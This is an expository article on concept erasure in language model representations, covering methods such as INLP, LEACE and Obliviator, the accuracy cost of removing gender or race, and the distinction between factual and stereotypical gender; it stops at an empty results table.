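# What a model loses when gender or race is erased from its representations

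## Concept erasure and the information lost with it

Concept erasure is the practice of editing the numbers inside a neural network until they no longer contain information about a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender or race. Gender, for example, correlates with occupation, with the pronoun that fits a word and with the diseases a patient is likely to have, so removing gender tends to remove some of this information too.

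Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, removed gender from the vectors used by a classifier that sorts short online biographies by profession. Its accuracy fell from 79.89% to 78.14%. The loss looks minor, especially since the typical gap between its accuracy for men and for women in the same profession narrowed from about 16 percentage points to 12.

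The result is much less even across individual professions. The classifier recognised 15 of the 28 professions less often for both men and women, and 7 more often for both. Its success rate fell from 62% to 48% for male pastors and from 81% to 76% for female nurses, but rose from 36% to 43% for female surgeons. Some of these changes are noise. Zhu and colleagues ran everything five times, and after erasure the rates for pastors and for female nurses varied by about eight points from run to run. The 5-point fall for female nurses could therefore easily be chance, though the 14-point fall for male pastors probably isn't.

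### Representations, directions and probes

A language model turns each word or text it processes into a vector, or list of numbers, called a *representation* at each of its layers. In the base version of BERT, an older Google language model used in much of this research, each representation has 768 numbers.

No single number in a word's vector means "female", but subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a direction in the space. Words that texts associate with men tend to lie further along this direction, and words that texts associate with women tend to lie further back. A direction along which an attribute varies is called a *concept direction*.

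A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict an attribute from the representation alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe predicts gender well, the representation contains gender in some form. The weights of a linear probe form a direction, so training one is also a way to find where a concept lies.

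Using probes to find gender directions works better than picking word pairs by hand. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed ten hand-picked directions (he/she, mother/father, John/Mary and so on) from a set of word vectors, and a linear classifier could still sort the words by gender with 80.7% accuracy. When they removed ten directions that probes had found, accuracy dropped to 54.4%. According to the paper, gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, most of which nobody would think of.

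A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each representation as a few active units, called latents, from a very large set, and then to rebuild the original from them. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, so that they could switch off the latents for gender and leave the others alone.

### How erasure works

The basic step is a subtraction. Find the concept direction, scale it to length one and call it $v$. For each representation $x$, measure how far $x$ extends along $v$, and take that much of $v$ away:

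$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose representations had only two numbers, with $x = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The overlap $x \cdot v$ is 2, so the step subtracts $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The new vector has no overlap with $v$, so a probe that relied on $v$ now gives everybody the same score. But both of the original numbers have changed, and anything else that depended on them may have changed too.

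Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, produced the figures for pastors and nurses. It trains a probe, removes the direction the probe found, and repeats with a new probe on what remains until no probe beats guessing. LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula for the smallest edit that keeps every linear probe from beating guessing. Nonlinear erasers also target curved and irregular traces of the attribute, usually by training a network to rewrite the vectors.

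These methods aim for one of two goals. *Linear guardedness* means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the edited vectors better than a constant guess, such as always naming the most common group. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every group, which makes it easy to check. *Full independence* means that no classifier of any kind can recover the attribute. The gap between the two can be large. On the word vectors of Ravfogel and colleagues, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

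Linear guardedness is still useful because the last layer of a typical classifier is itself linear. If no linear classifier can find gender in the vectors that enter that layer, the layer can't use gender either. But the guarantee covers a dataset as a whole, so a linear classifier might still find gender among the nurses alone. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each new probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

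Full independence is much harder to establish, because a new probe may recover the attribute even if every earlier one failed. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) partly recovered the attribute from the output of earlier nonlinear erasers just by using a suitable classifier. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that hiding an attribute from a general nonlinear adversary always damages the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

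Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) made the most recent attempt in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Their eraser compresses each representation into a new vector and is penalised for any statistical dependence between that vector and the attribute. A decoder then has to rebuild the original from the new vector plus the attribute. They prove that if the independence and the rebuilding are both perfect, the new vector loses only the attribute, but they say that training may not reach those conditions. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the attribute. That assumption is false for gender and occupation, though small departures from it did little harm in their simulations.

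### Why people erase gender and race

The aim of concept erasure is most often fairness. A company that uses a classifier to decide who sees a job advertisement or gets a loan may not want the decision to depend on gender or race. The obvious remedy is to delete the words that reveal them. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) removed first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from biographies before classifying them by occupation. Accuracy barely changed. The gaps between men and women shrank but did not close, and they still followed the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the remaining clues to the sound of candidates' shoes when an orchestra auditions players behind a curtain.

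The clues to gender in a biography are largely details of the person's work and life. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) lists the words that count most when a simple classifier guesses gender from biographies. Those associated with women include "husband" and "women", but also "nurse", "children" and "families", while those associated with men include "chief", "computer" and "software". Deleting all of these words would leave too little of the biography, so researchers instead try to remove gender from the model's representation of the text while keeping information such as occupation. Even complete erasure would not make the model's decisions fair by every standard, and Simai and colleagues warn that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection.

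Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, erase attributes for a different reason. A good probe shows that gender is present in a representation, but not whether the model uses it, so they erase gender and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as amnesic probing, and their test cases included grammatical categories such as noun and verb.

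The inference only works if the edit removes the concept and little else. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT, twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions and still left some of the grammatical information behind, whereas LEACE removed 17. If a model gets worse at filling in missing words after losing nearly half of its dimensions, it's hard to attribute the decline to the missing grammatical information in particular. Losing other information along with gender therefore gives an employer worse predictions and leads an experimenter to overestimate how much the model relied on gender.

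### Two datasets

Much of the evidence on gender comes from two collections of text. One is *Bias in Bios*, a set of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered from web crawls between 2014 and 2018. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, then kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which left 397,340 people. The classifier has to predict the job title from the text after the first sentence. In their made-up example, it has to predict "nurse" from a degree at Lehigh University and years of experience in weight-loss surgery and patient support.

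Gender in this dataset comes from the pronouns, so it is binary, a simplification the compilers acknowledge. The occupations vary widely in size (118,400 professors, 1,406 rappers), and people with an online biography are not representative of the workforce.

*WinoBias* (Zhao et al., 2018) tests coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Each item contains two occupations and a pronoun, as in this example from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025): "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery." "He" is the mechanic, and because the stereotypical mechanic is a man, the item counts as pro-stereotypical. Changing "he" to "she" makes the item anti-stereotypical. The answer is still the mechanic, but a model that relies on the stereotype will tend to choose the clerk.

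Neither dataset covers race, so Ravfogel and colleagues and Simai and colleagues both use a collection of tweets for that. The tweets' "race" labels are guesses based on the writers' dialect, made without asking the writers.

### Collateral loss

Holstege and colleagues describe how erasing gender from a system that screens CVs can make it worse at identifying people's professions, because some professions are strongly associated with one gender. *Collateral loss* is the damage erasure does to information that the model could properly have used, because that information correlated with the erased attribute.

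A calculation on Bias in Bios shows that some of it is unavoidable. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, point out that someone who knows only a person's occupation can guess that person's gender correctly at least 62% of the time in this dataset. A representation that reveals occupation perfectly must therefore reveal gender that well too. If an eraser pushes the best possible guess below 62%, perfect accuracy on occupation is out of reach, however clever the eraser. (Actual classifiers get only around 80% of occupations right to begin with, so the argument doesn't say how many points a given system will lose.)

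Not every drop in accuracy after erasure is collateral loss. Some of it comes from imprecise methods. INLP in particular damages useful parts of a representation that have nothing to do with the erased concept, which a more careful method can avoid. Some of the drop is intended. If a classifier had been guessing "nurse" partly because the text said "she", it will do worse on female nurses once that shortcut is gone, and many people would call this a success. Others would reply that the link between "she" and nursing is real and that a model may use it. People disagree about whether a correlation is *warranted*, meaning that a model may properly rely on it for the task, and measuring accuracy can't resolve the disagreement.

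The 14 points that the classifier lost on male pastors could be any mixture of these. Separating them requires knowing why erasing an attribute damages information correlated with it, which part of that damage is a real loss, and how large that part is.

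## Why erasing a correlated attribute has a cost

INLP targeted only gender, but the classifier of Zhu and colleagues recognised fewer male pastors afterwards. A representation encodes gender partly in the same numbers as facts that correlate with it, such as a person's job, so erasing gender also erases some information about the job. The amount lost depends on how strictly one erases gender. Under linear guardedness, a short calculation gives the exact loss. Full independence loses more information and limits the accuracy that any method can reach.

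### What linear erasure removes

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance between the attribute and every single number in the representation. For gender the proof takes one line. Let $A$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let $X_i$ be one of the numbers. Then

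$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, A) = P(A=1)\,\big(E[X_i \mid A=1] - E[X_i]\big)$$

The right-hand side is zero exactly when the women's average equals everyone's average, and equal averages are the condition for linear guardedness.

The covariances of all the numbers with gender form a vector, $c$, which points from the men's average representation towards the women's. An affine eraser multiplies each representation by a matrix $P$ and adds a constant. This changes the covariances to $Pc$, so the eraser achieves linear guardedness if and only if $Pc = 0$. Linear guardedness places no other restriction on $P$.

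LEACE chooses the rest so as to move the vectors as little as possible. Its formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} Q\,W\,(x - E[X])$$

The matrix $W$ *whitens* the vectors: it stretches and squeezes the whole cloud of them until the variance is equal in every direction and no two numbers correlate. $Q$ then picks out the part of the whitened vector that lies along the gender direction, $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from $x$. If the attribute has only two values and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the representation has an inverse, this simplifies to

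$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - E[X])}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c$$

The numerator is the best linear prediction of gender from the whole vector $x$, measured from its average. LEACE shifts the vector along $c$ in proportion to this prediction. The $\Sigma^{-1}$ comes from whitening and keeps the prediction from counting the same clue several times when several numbers repeat it. LEACE generally measures along one direction and moves the vector along another (an "oblique" projection), which lets it disturb the vectors less than the simpler step of subtracting $(x \cdot v)\,v$, which uses the same direction for both.

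"Smallest possible edit" has a precise meaning. Among all affine edits that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE has the lowest mean squared distance between the old vectors and the new ones, and Belrose and colleagues prove that this remains true however one weights the different directions. But the distance has nothing to do with any task. A short move can wipe out the one number that a profession classifier needed. If someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited vectors, it doesn't even matter which eraser they used, as long as it flattened only $c$. All such erasers leave the same set of linear scores, namely those that don't correlate with gender. (SPLINCE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, uses the freedom in $P$ to protect the covariance with the task label.)

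A small edit helps when the rest of the network stays unchanged, because the later layers were trained on the original vectors. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte under LEACE, and to 3.24 under SAL, an older eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between the numbers in each vector. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

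Even the gentlest linear eraser has to give something up, as a representation with only two numbers shows. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The gender score is $z = x_1$, and the job score, which measures how well a text fits some job, is

$$y = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$$

The job score $y$ also has variance 1 ($0.36 + 0.64$), and its correlation with the gender score is 0.6. Before erasure, a linear model predicts $y$ perfectly. These vectors are already white, so LEACE just subtracts $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$. The best remaining linear prediction of $y$ is $0.8\,x_2$, which has variance 0.64, so erasure reduces the linearly predictable share of the job score's variance from 100% to 64%.

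The missing 36% is the square of the correlation, $0.6^2$. The same rule holds in any number of dimensions, where the correlation is between the best linear prediction of the task and the best linear prediction of the attribute. No linear eraser can avoid this loss, because any linear score that tracked $y$ more closely than $x_2$ does would correlate with $z$.

The effect on individuals can be large. If two people have the representations $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 2)$, both have a job score of 1, but after erasure the best estimates of their scores are 0.4 and 1.6. Rearranging the formula gives $x_2 = (y - 0.6z)/0.8$, so the surviving coordinate $x_2$ describes how far a person's job score is above or below what their gender score would predict.

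In real biographies the correlations are much weaker than 0.6. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists the numbers of men and women in each profession in the Bias in Bios training set. By those counts, the correlation between being a nurse and being a woman is 0.20, the strongest for any of the 28 professions, and its square is 4%. For surgeons, who come next, the square is 1.4%. These figures are only a rough guide, since BERT's vectors encode neither gender nor profession perfectly, but they make a small loss unsurprising. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's vectors for the biographies, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% after they refitted the classifier. The gap between men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after refitting.

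### Why one bit can matter

Full independence also rules out nonlinear traces of the attribute, so covariance can't measure how much the representation loses. Information theory has a more general measure. The *entropy* $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The *mutual information* $I(X';X)$ is the number of bits of information that the edited representation $X'$ contains about the original $X$. Full independence means that $X'$ contains no information about the attribute $A$, or $I(X';A) = 0$.

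*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what can survive:

$$I(X';X) \le H(X \mid A)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the original representation that remains once one knows the person's gender. The derivation is short. The eraser works from $X$ alone, so adding $A$ to $X$ tells one nothing more about $X'$. It follows that

$$I(X';X) = I(X';X,A) = I(X';A) + I(X';X \mid A)$$

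The middle term is zero by assumption, and the last can't exceed $H(X \mid A)$.

The paper assumes that the eraser has no access to the gender label itself. It also assumes that there are finitely many groups and finitely many possible representations, with more representations than groups. This is natural for word vectors, since a vocabulary is finite, but more of an idealisation for whole texts. Finally, it assumes that no representation belongs to both a man and a woman, so gender can always be determined from the vector. This is nearly true for biographies, where Akbari and colleagues start from vectors that can be used to predict gender with 99.4% accuracy.

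Under these assumptions, the unavoidable loss is $H(A)$, the entropy of the attribute, which is one bit for two equally large groups. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether somebody is a surgeon, also contains at most one bit, so losing one bit can matter even in a representation of 768 numbers.

A hypothetical group of 100 people has 40 male surgeons, 10 male nurses, 10 female surgeons and 40 female nurses. The representation records only gender and job, so there are four different vectors. An eraser can hide gender by giving the 40 male surgeons and the 40 female nurses one new vector, and the 10 male nurses and the 10 female surgeons another. Equally many men and women share each new vector, so gender is completely hidden. The total information falls from 1.72 bits to 0.72, the smallest loss that the bound permits. But equally many surgeons and nurses also share each new vector,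 so on its own it carries no information about job, whereas the original vectors carried one bit. The remaining 0.72 bits record whether a person has the job that is typical of their gender.

The paper recommends a similar eraser, which maps each group one-to-one onto a shared set of vectors. It reaches the limit when the groups' distributions are equal up to a relabelling, as they are here (80% and 20% in both groups). In experiments on synthetic data of this kind, the method did reach the limit. When the distributions differed in shape, it still hid the attribute but kept less information. The paper's measure counts every bit equally because the aim is to preserve information for any later task. Anyone with a particular task in mind needs a limit on errors in that task.

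### A ceiling on accuracy

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved such a limit for yes-or-no labels. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the label. If a representation is fully independent of gender, any classifier that uses it must give the label to equal shares of men and women, a condition known as demographic parity. The theorem states that the error rates of the two groups then add up to at least the gap in their base rates:

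$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{men}} + \mathrm{Err}_{\text{women}} \ge \big|\,\text{base rate}_{\text{men}} - \text{base rate}_{\text{women}}\,\big|$$

In the example of the surgeons and nurses, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons. Suppose that after erasure the classifier labels the same share $q$ of each group as surgeons. It then mislabels at least $|0.8 - q|$ of the men, because the share it labels as surgeons differs from the true share by that much. For the same reason, it mislabels at least $|q - 0.2|$ of the women. These two error rates add up to at least 0.6 for any $q$. If the groups are the same size, the average error is therefore at least 30%, and accuracy is at most 70%. Before erasure, it could have been 100%.

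When the groups differ in size, the theorem constrains overall accuracy less. If only one person in ten were a woman, a classifier could label all the men correctly, mislabel 60% of the women and still be right 94% of the time. But whatever the group sizes, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap, which here is 30%.

Even 70% accuracy is optimistic. A classifier could reach it by labeling everyone correctly except 30 of the 40 female nurses, whom it labels as surgeons, so that 80% of each gender is labeled "surgeon". This requires an eraser that treats female nurses differently from male nurses, which it can only do by using gender before removing it. If the eraser instead treats all nurses alike and all surgeons alike, 80% of the men's edited vectors are surgeon vectors, compared with 20% of the women's. These two mixtures can match only if surgeon and nurse vectors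 are indistinguishable, which reduces accuracy to 50%, no better than chance.

The bound is zero if equal shares of men and women have the label, because a perfect classifier then satisfies demographic parity without making any errors. This is true of a decorrelated test set, where erasing an attribute can even improve accuracy. Han and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on tweets in which race and sentiment were strongly linked and tested them on tweets in which they weren't. Applying INLP to race raised accuracy from 72.5% to 73.2%, presumably because the unedited classifier relied on race to predict sentiment. But erasure can still reduce accuracy when the bound is zero. If an eraser merges surgeons with nurses because the data it was fitted on was imbalanced, they stay merged on balanced data too.

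The theorem sets a minimum for total error, and mistakes the classifier was already making count towards it, so when a classifier is far from perfect, erasing an attribute need not add many more. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. Without any erasure, the two groups' error rates already added up to 27.5 points, well above the base-rate gap of 19.7, which left room to hide gender without a large increase in errors. Training against an adversary that tried to recover gender reduced the gap between the shares of men and women labelled as high earners from 18.9 points to 3.2, while overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A much stronger adversary reduced the gap by another 0.4 points and raised overall error to 20.1%.

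Partial erasure, which leaves a little dependence on gender, also lowers the bound. If a classifier still gives the label to different shares of men and women, one can subtract that difference from the base-rate gap.

These errors are measured against the recorded labels. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) points out that if those labels are biased, the measured loss is biased too. For instance, university grades may be a poor measure of a student's potential. In a simulation where the true potential was known, a fair decision rule did worse than an unfair one when judged against the recorded labels, but about equally well when judged against the true ones. I expect this to matter less for job titles, which a biography states, than for a label such as "promising candidate".

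### Does a better language model avoid the cost?

Akbari and colleagues doubt that a model has to lose much when gender is erased from its representations of biographies. Their eraser, Obliviator, is designed to make the representation fully independent of the attribute. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which adds up squared covariances between many smooth nonlinear functions of the representation and of the attribute. Given a rich enough family of functions, the total is zero only if the two are independent. This extends the zero-covariance test behind LEACE to nonlinear relationships.

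Obliviator works in rounds. In each round, a small network rewrites the vectors to make them less dependent on gender while keeping them dependent on the original vectors and on those from the previous round. In the supervised version, the network also keeps them dependent on the profession labels. A second step then finds functions of the new vectors that correlate strongly with the information worth keeping and have zero covariance with gender. Their values become the input to the next round. When Akbari and colleagues tried using a single round, the accuracy on both gender and profession fell, then levelled off before gender was fully erased.

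Three small neural networks and seven support vector machines (another type of classifier) served as probes for remaining gender information, and the reported result is the best of the ten. In one trial, the neural probes did no better than chance, while a support vector machine still recovered gender about 80% of the time.

Akbari and colleagues plotted profession accuracy against gender accuracy after each round of erasure. On BERT's original vectors, profession accuracy declined visibly as gender accuracy approached chance, and it declined more steeply near the end when no profession labels guided the erasure. The curves for GPT-2 were much the same, and those for a small Llama model were better. The best result came from the 4,096-number vectors of DeepSeek-LLM-7B with profession labels as a guide, where gender accuracy fell to about chance and profession accuracy fell only slightly.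 Older erasers never brought gender accuracy that low. The best of them left it about 8 points above chance on BERT's original vectors and about 14 points above on vectors fine-tuned for the task.

Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects the dependencies a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". The comparison supports the claim about models because BERT and DeepSeek were tested with the same biographies and erasure procedure, so the difference between their curves must come from the vectors. Akbari and colleagues think that more capable models encode gender and profession more separately.

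If predictions must be fully independent of gender, accuracy across the 28 professions can be at most 89.5%. This ceiling comes from extending Zhao and Gordon's argument to 28 professions, with the base-rate gap defined as the share of women who would have to change profession for the women's distribution to match the men's. That share is 22.7% by the counts of Han and colleagues. Total error is lowest when all the forced errors fall on women, who are the smaller group at 46.1% of the dataset. The forced errors then affect $0.461 \times 0.227$, or 10.5% of everyone.

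Classifiers usually get about 80% right, so a mild loss is compatible with the ceiling, however inherent the link between gender and profession is. The DeepSeek result therefore can't show that the link is absent, only that today's classifiers are too inaccurate for it to limit their accuracy. A classifier that got 95% right would lose at least five and a half points, whichever language model supplied the vectors.

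Boddeti, who also worked on Obliviator, had already helped draw the distinction missing here. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) separates two limits. The *label-space* trade-off depends only on how the task label and the group are related, and no algorithm can beat it. The *data-space* trade-off also depends on the inputs, and it is usually worse because removing the group can make the label harder to recover from them. They estimated both for image classification, and most of the more than 1,000 pretrained models they examined fell well short of what was achievable. Replacing BERT with DeepSeek can recover some of that avoidable loss, but it can't change the label-space limit, which is where the 89.5% comes from.

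The erasure may also have been incomplete. Full independence would make the classifier predict each profession at the same rate for men and women, but on DeepSeek's vectors the average difference per profession fell only from 0.0205 to 0.0120. If this is a plain average over the 28 professions, about 17% of the women would still need a different predicted profession for their distribution to match the men's, compared with 29% before erasure. With that much dependence left, the ceiling on accuracy rises to about 97%, which barely limits the classifier.

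The strongest evidence against Akbari and colleagues' conclusion comes from another of their own experiments, which used tweets. They kept the language model fixed and changed only how strongly race and sentiment were linked in the data. In the most skewed version, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, the same proportions as for the surgeons and nurses. They then applied Obliviator without sentiment labels until a probe could identify race only 55% of the time.

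| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy after erasure | Ceiling under full independence, for data with this skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 90% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 70% |

When race and sentiment were not linked, erasing race lowered the sentiment score by less than one point. With the strongest link, it lowered the score by more than 14 points, although the same model had produced the vectors. Most of that drop was unnecessary, since at 80% a drop of about two and a half points would have been enough to meet the ceiling. Without sentiment labels, an eraser cannot identify the information the task needs, so it can easily merge happy tweets with sad ones, as the two-job eraser merged surgeons with nurses.

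Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss from erasing race to biased sampling, since a skewed sample distorts the relationship between race and sentiment. That explanation fits tweets that researchers selected to be skewed, but not nurses, about nine in ten of whom are women in Bias in Bios. If the imbalance also exists in the population, a representative sample will reproduce it, and erasing gender will still cause a loss.

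## Gender by definition and gender by stereotype

Most of the erasers described so far treat gender as a single attribute. LEACE removes the difference between the average vectors for men and for women, whether it comes from "queen", "she" or "nurse". Few people would mind if a model stopped assuming that nurses are women, but a model that loses the gender of "queen" loses part of the word's meaning.

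*Factual gender* is gender that is part of a word's meaning, as in "king", or is stated in the text, as in "the woman". *Stereotypical gender* is gender that a model infers from a social association, for example when it continues a sentence about a nurse with "she". An eraser that removed only stereotypical gender would avoid much of the collateral loss on pronouns.

### Hard cases

"Waitress" has factual gender because the word means a woman who serves at tables, while "nurse" does not, since a man can be a nurse. Other words are harder to classify. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), an early paper on removing gender from word vectors, lists "maid" as female by definition. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) lists it as a female stereotype, alongside "nurse" and "secretary". *GKnow* also lists the adjectives "feminine" and "masculine"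 as stereotypes, which is hard to defend.

Context can give a neutral word a factual gender. If a person wrote "The nurse said her shift was over", "her" probably indicates the nurse's gender, and a later "she" is consistent with it. If a model was given only "The nurse said" and added "her shift was over" itself, it guessed the gender from a stereotype. In "The nurse said her fever was down", "her" is more likely to be a patient, so one has to work out whom a pronoun refers to before knowing whose gender it shows.

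A first name is a statistical clue to gender, like "nurse" but stronger. "Mary" does not refer to a woman by definition. Veloso and Schütze still follow earlier research in counting names as factual gender, but they concede that this assumption can be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models they tested, gave the expected pronoun an average probability of about 0.78 after a name. After words that are gendered by definition, such as "sister" or "uncle", the average was only 0.55 for women and 0.66 for men.

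This reliance on names can harm people whose pronouns aren't the ones their name suggests. *MISGENDERED* (2023) tested whether language models used the pronouns a person had declared. For neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe"), LLaMA-7B succeeded only 16.5% of the time, or 51.6% after seeing two examples. The paper suggests this happened because neopronouns are rare in training text and the models had memorised links between names and pronouns. These models are several generations old, but the conflict is a general one between a pronoun stated as fact in the text and a name that is only a clue.

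"Pregnant patient" raises a different difficulty. Nearly all pregnant patients are women, but some are trans men or non-binary people, so strictly the phrase describes a person's body, not their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues left "pregnant" off their list of gendered words but included "menopause" and "uterus".

### Exempting words from erasure

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied vectors that word2vec had learned from Google News articles, with one fixed vector of 300 numbers for each word. They asked ten American crowd workers to judge 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" that the vectors had produced. At least half of the workers judged 72 analogies appropriate, and at least half judged 29 stereotyped. All ten accepted waitress/waiter, and nine called nurse/surgeon a stereotype. Hairdresser/barber got six votes as appropriate and five as a stereotype, so at least one worker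 thought it was both.

In 2015, Ben Schmidt had already proposed removing gender from word vectors altogether. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep it in words that are gendered by definition, so their *neutralize* step exempts those words. For each neutral word, it subtracts the gender component, as the basic eraser does, and rescales the result to length one.

To choose the exempt words, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for terms such as "female", "man" or "sister" and then went through the results by hand. When in doubt, they classed a word as neutral. This left 218 words, which a linear classifier then extended to 6,449 of the three million entries in the full vocabulary. The original 218 include "king", "waitress" and "ovarian cancer", but also "lion", "beard" and "feminism". The list omits "nurse" and "breast cancer", and it includes "actress" and "heroine"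 but not "actor" or "hero". They call the choice partly subjective and say that it should ideally fit the application.

Neutralizing alone leaves some differences between the members of a pair. For example, the vector for "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", only partly because of the gender direction. A further step, *equalize*, makes the two vectors in a pair differ only in gender, so that every neutral word is equally far from both.

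Suppose that three numbers describe each word: its gender, its link with childcare and its link with exemptions from rules. Before the step, let

$$\text{grandmother} = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0), \qquad \text{grandfather} = (-0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$$

Equalizing averages the last two numbers and adjusts the gender number so that each vector still has length one:

$$\text{grandmother} = (0.82,\ 0.4,\ 0.4), \qquad \text{grandfather} = (-0.82,\ 0.4,\ 0.4)$$

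Equalizing makes "babysit" fit "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally well, but it does the same for "regulation". To grandfather a regulation is to let existing cases carry on under the old rules, and "grandmother" has no such meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues give this example as a drawback of equalizing, and they offer a softer method that changes the vectors less. The distinction between factual and stereotypical gender doesn't help here, because word2vec has only one vector for "grandfather", which is male in "my grandfather" but has no gender as a verb.

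Neutralizing and equalizing together reduced the share of stereotyped analogies from 19% to 6% and hardly changed the vectors' scores on standard tests of word meaning. The edit changed the completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician". But the edit was shallow. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a linear classifier can still find gender after hand-picked directions are removed.

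### Looking for separate signals

A list of exempt words is of little use for BERT, because BERT computes a new vector for "nurse" in every sentence, and that vector can pick up the gender of a nearby "her". In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) therefore looked for the two kinds of gender in the vectors rather than in the vocabulary, using two versions of BERT and a related model, ELECTRA.

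They first measured how strongly a noun pushes a model towards one pronoun. In a sentence such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because ___ was caring", they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she", and then did the same with the noun hidden as well:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{noun shown})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{noun shown})} - \log\frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{noun hidden})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{noun hidden})}$$

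The subtraction removes any preference that comes from the rest of the sentence. A negative score means that the noun makes "she" more likely. Averaged over the three models, "waitress" scored −2.15, "nurse" −1.84, "maid" −1.79 and "nun" −1.35. "King" scored 0.94 and "carpenter" 0.87. The models' predictions therefore don't follow the distinction between definition and stereotype, because "nurse", which is female only by stereotype, suggests a woman more strongly than "nun", which is female by definition.

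The two signals might still occupy different parts of the vectors. To test this, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained a probe that rotates each vector into new coordinates and then learns two sets of weights. One set predicts the stereotype score of a visible noun from the vector of a hidden pronoun. The other predicts the gender of a visible pronoun from the vector of a hidden noun. Most weights ended up near zero, and the coordinates with larger weights are the ones that carry each signal. Depending on the model, 18 to 80 coordinates carried the stereotype signal, and some of these also carried factual gender.

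They then built two filters. The plain filter sets every coordinate that carries the stereotype to zero. The sparing filter keeps such a coordinate if its weight for factual gender is larger. In ELECTRA, the plain filter reduced the mean squared score of neutral nouns from 0.367 to 0.124, but it also removed almost all the gender of nouns such as "queen", whose score fell from 1.360 to 0.100. The sparing filter reduced the two scores to 0.186 and 0.901, so it kept most of the factual gender but left more of the stereotype.

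### Why coreference needs factual gender

In "The aunt phoned the uncle after she got home", only the pronoun's gender identifies who got home. Changing "she" to "he" changes the answer. Suppose a model scores each candidate by taking the dot product of the pronoun's vector and the noun's, and one coordinate stands for gender, with +1 for "she" and "aunt" and −1 for "he" and "uncle". For "she", this coordinate adds 1 to the aunt's score and subtracts 1 from the uncle's. Erasing the coordinate by setting it to zero removes its effect on both scores, and the model has to rely on word order or on which reading seems more plausible. If "she" and "he" don't differ in any other way, both versions of the sentence get the same answer, which is wrong for one of them, so accuracy on such pairs can't exceed 50%.

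Limisiewicz and Mareček tested a related ability with GAP, a collection of 8,908 paragraphs, most of which refer to a person by name. They hid one pronoun and checked whether the model could fill it in. The table gives the share of correct answers when they filtered only the top layer.

| Model | Hidden pronoun | Before | Plain filter | Sparing filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
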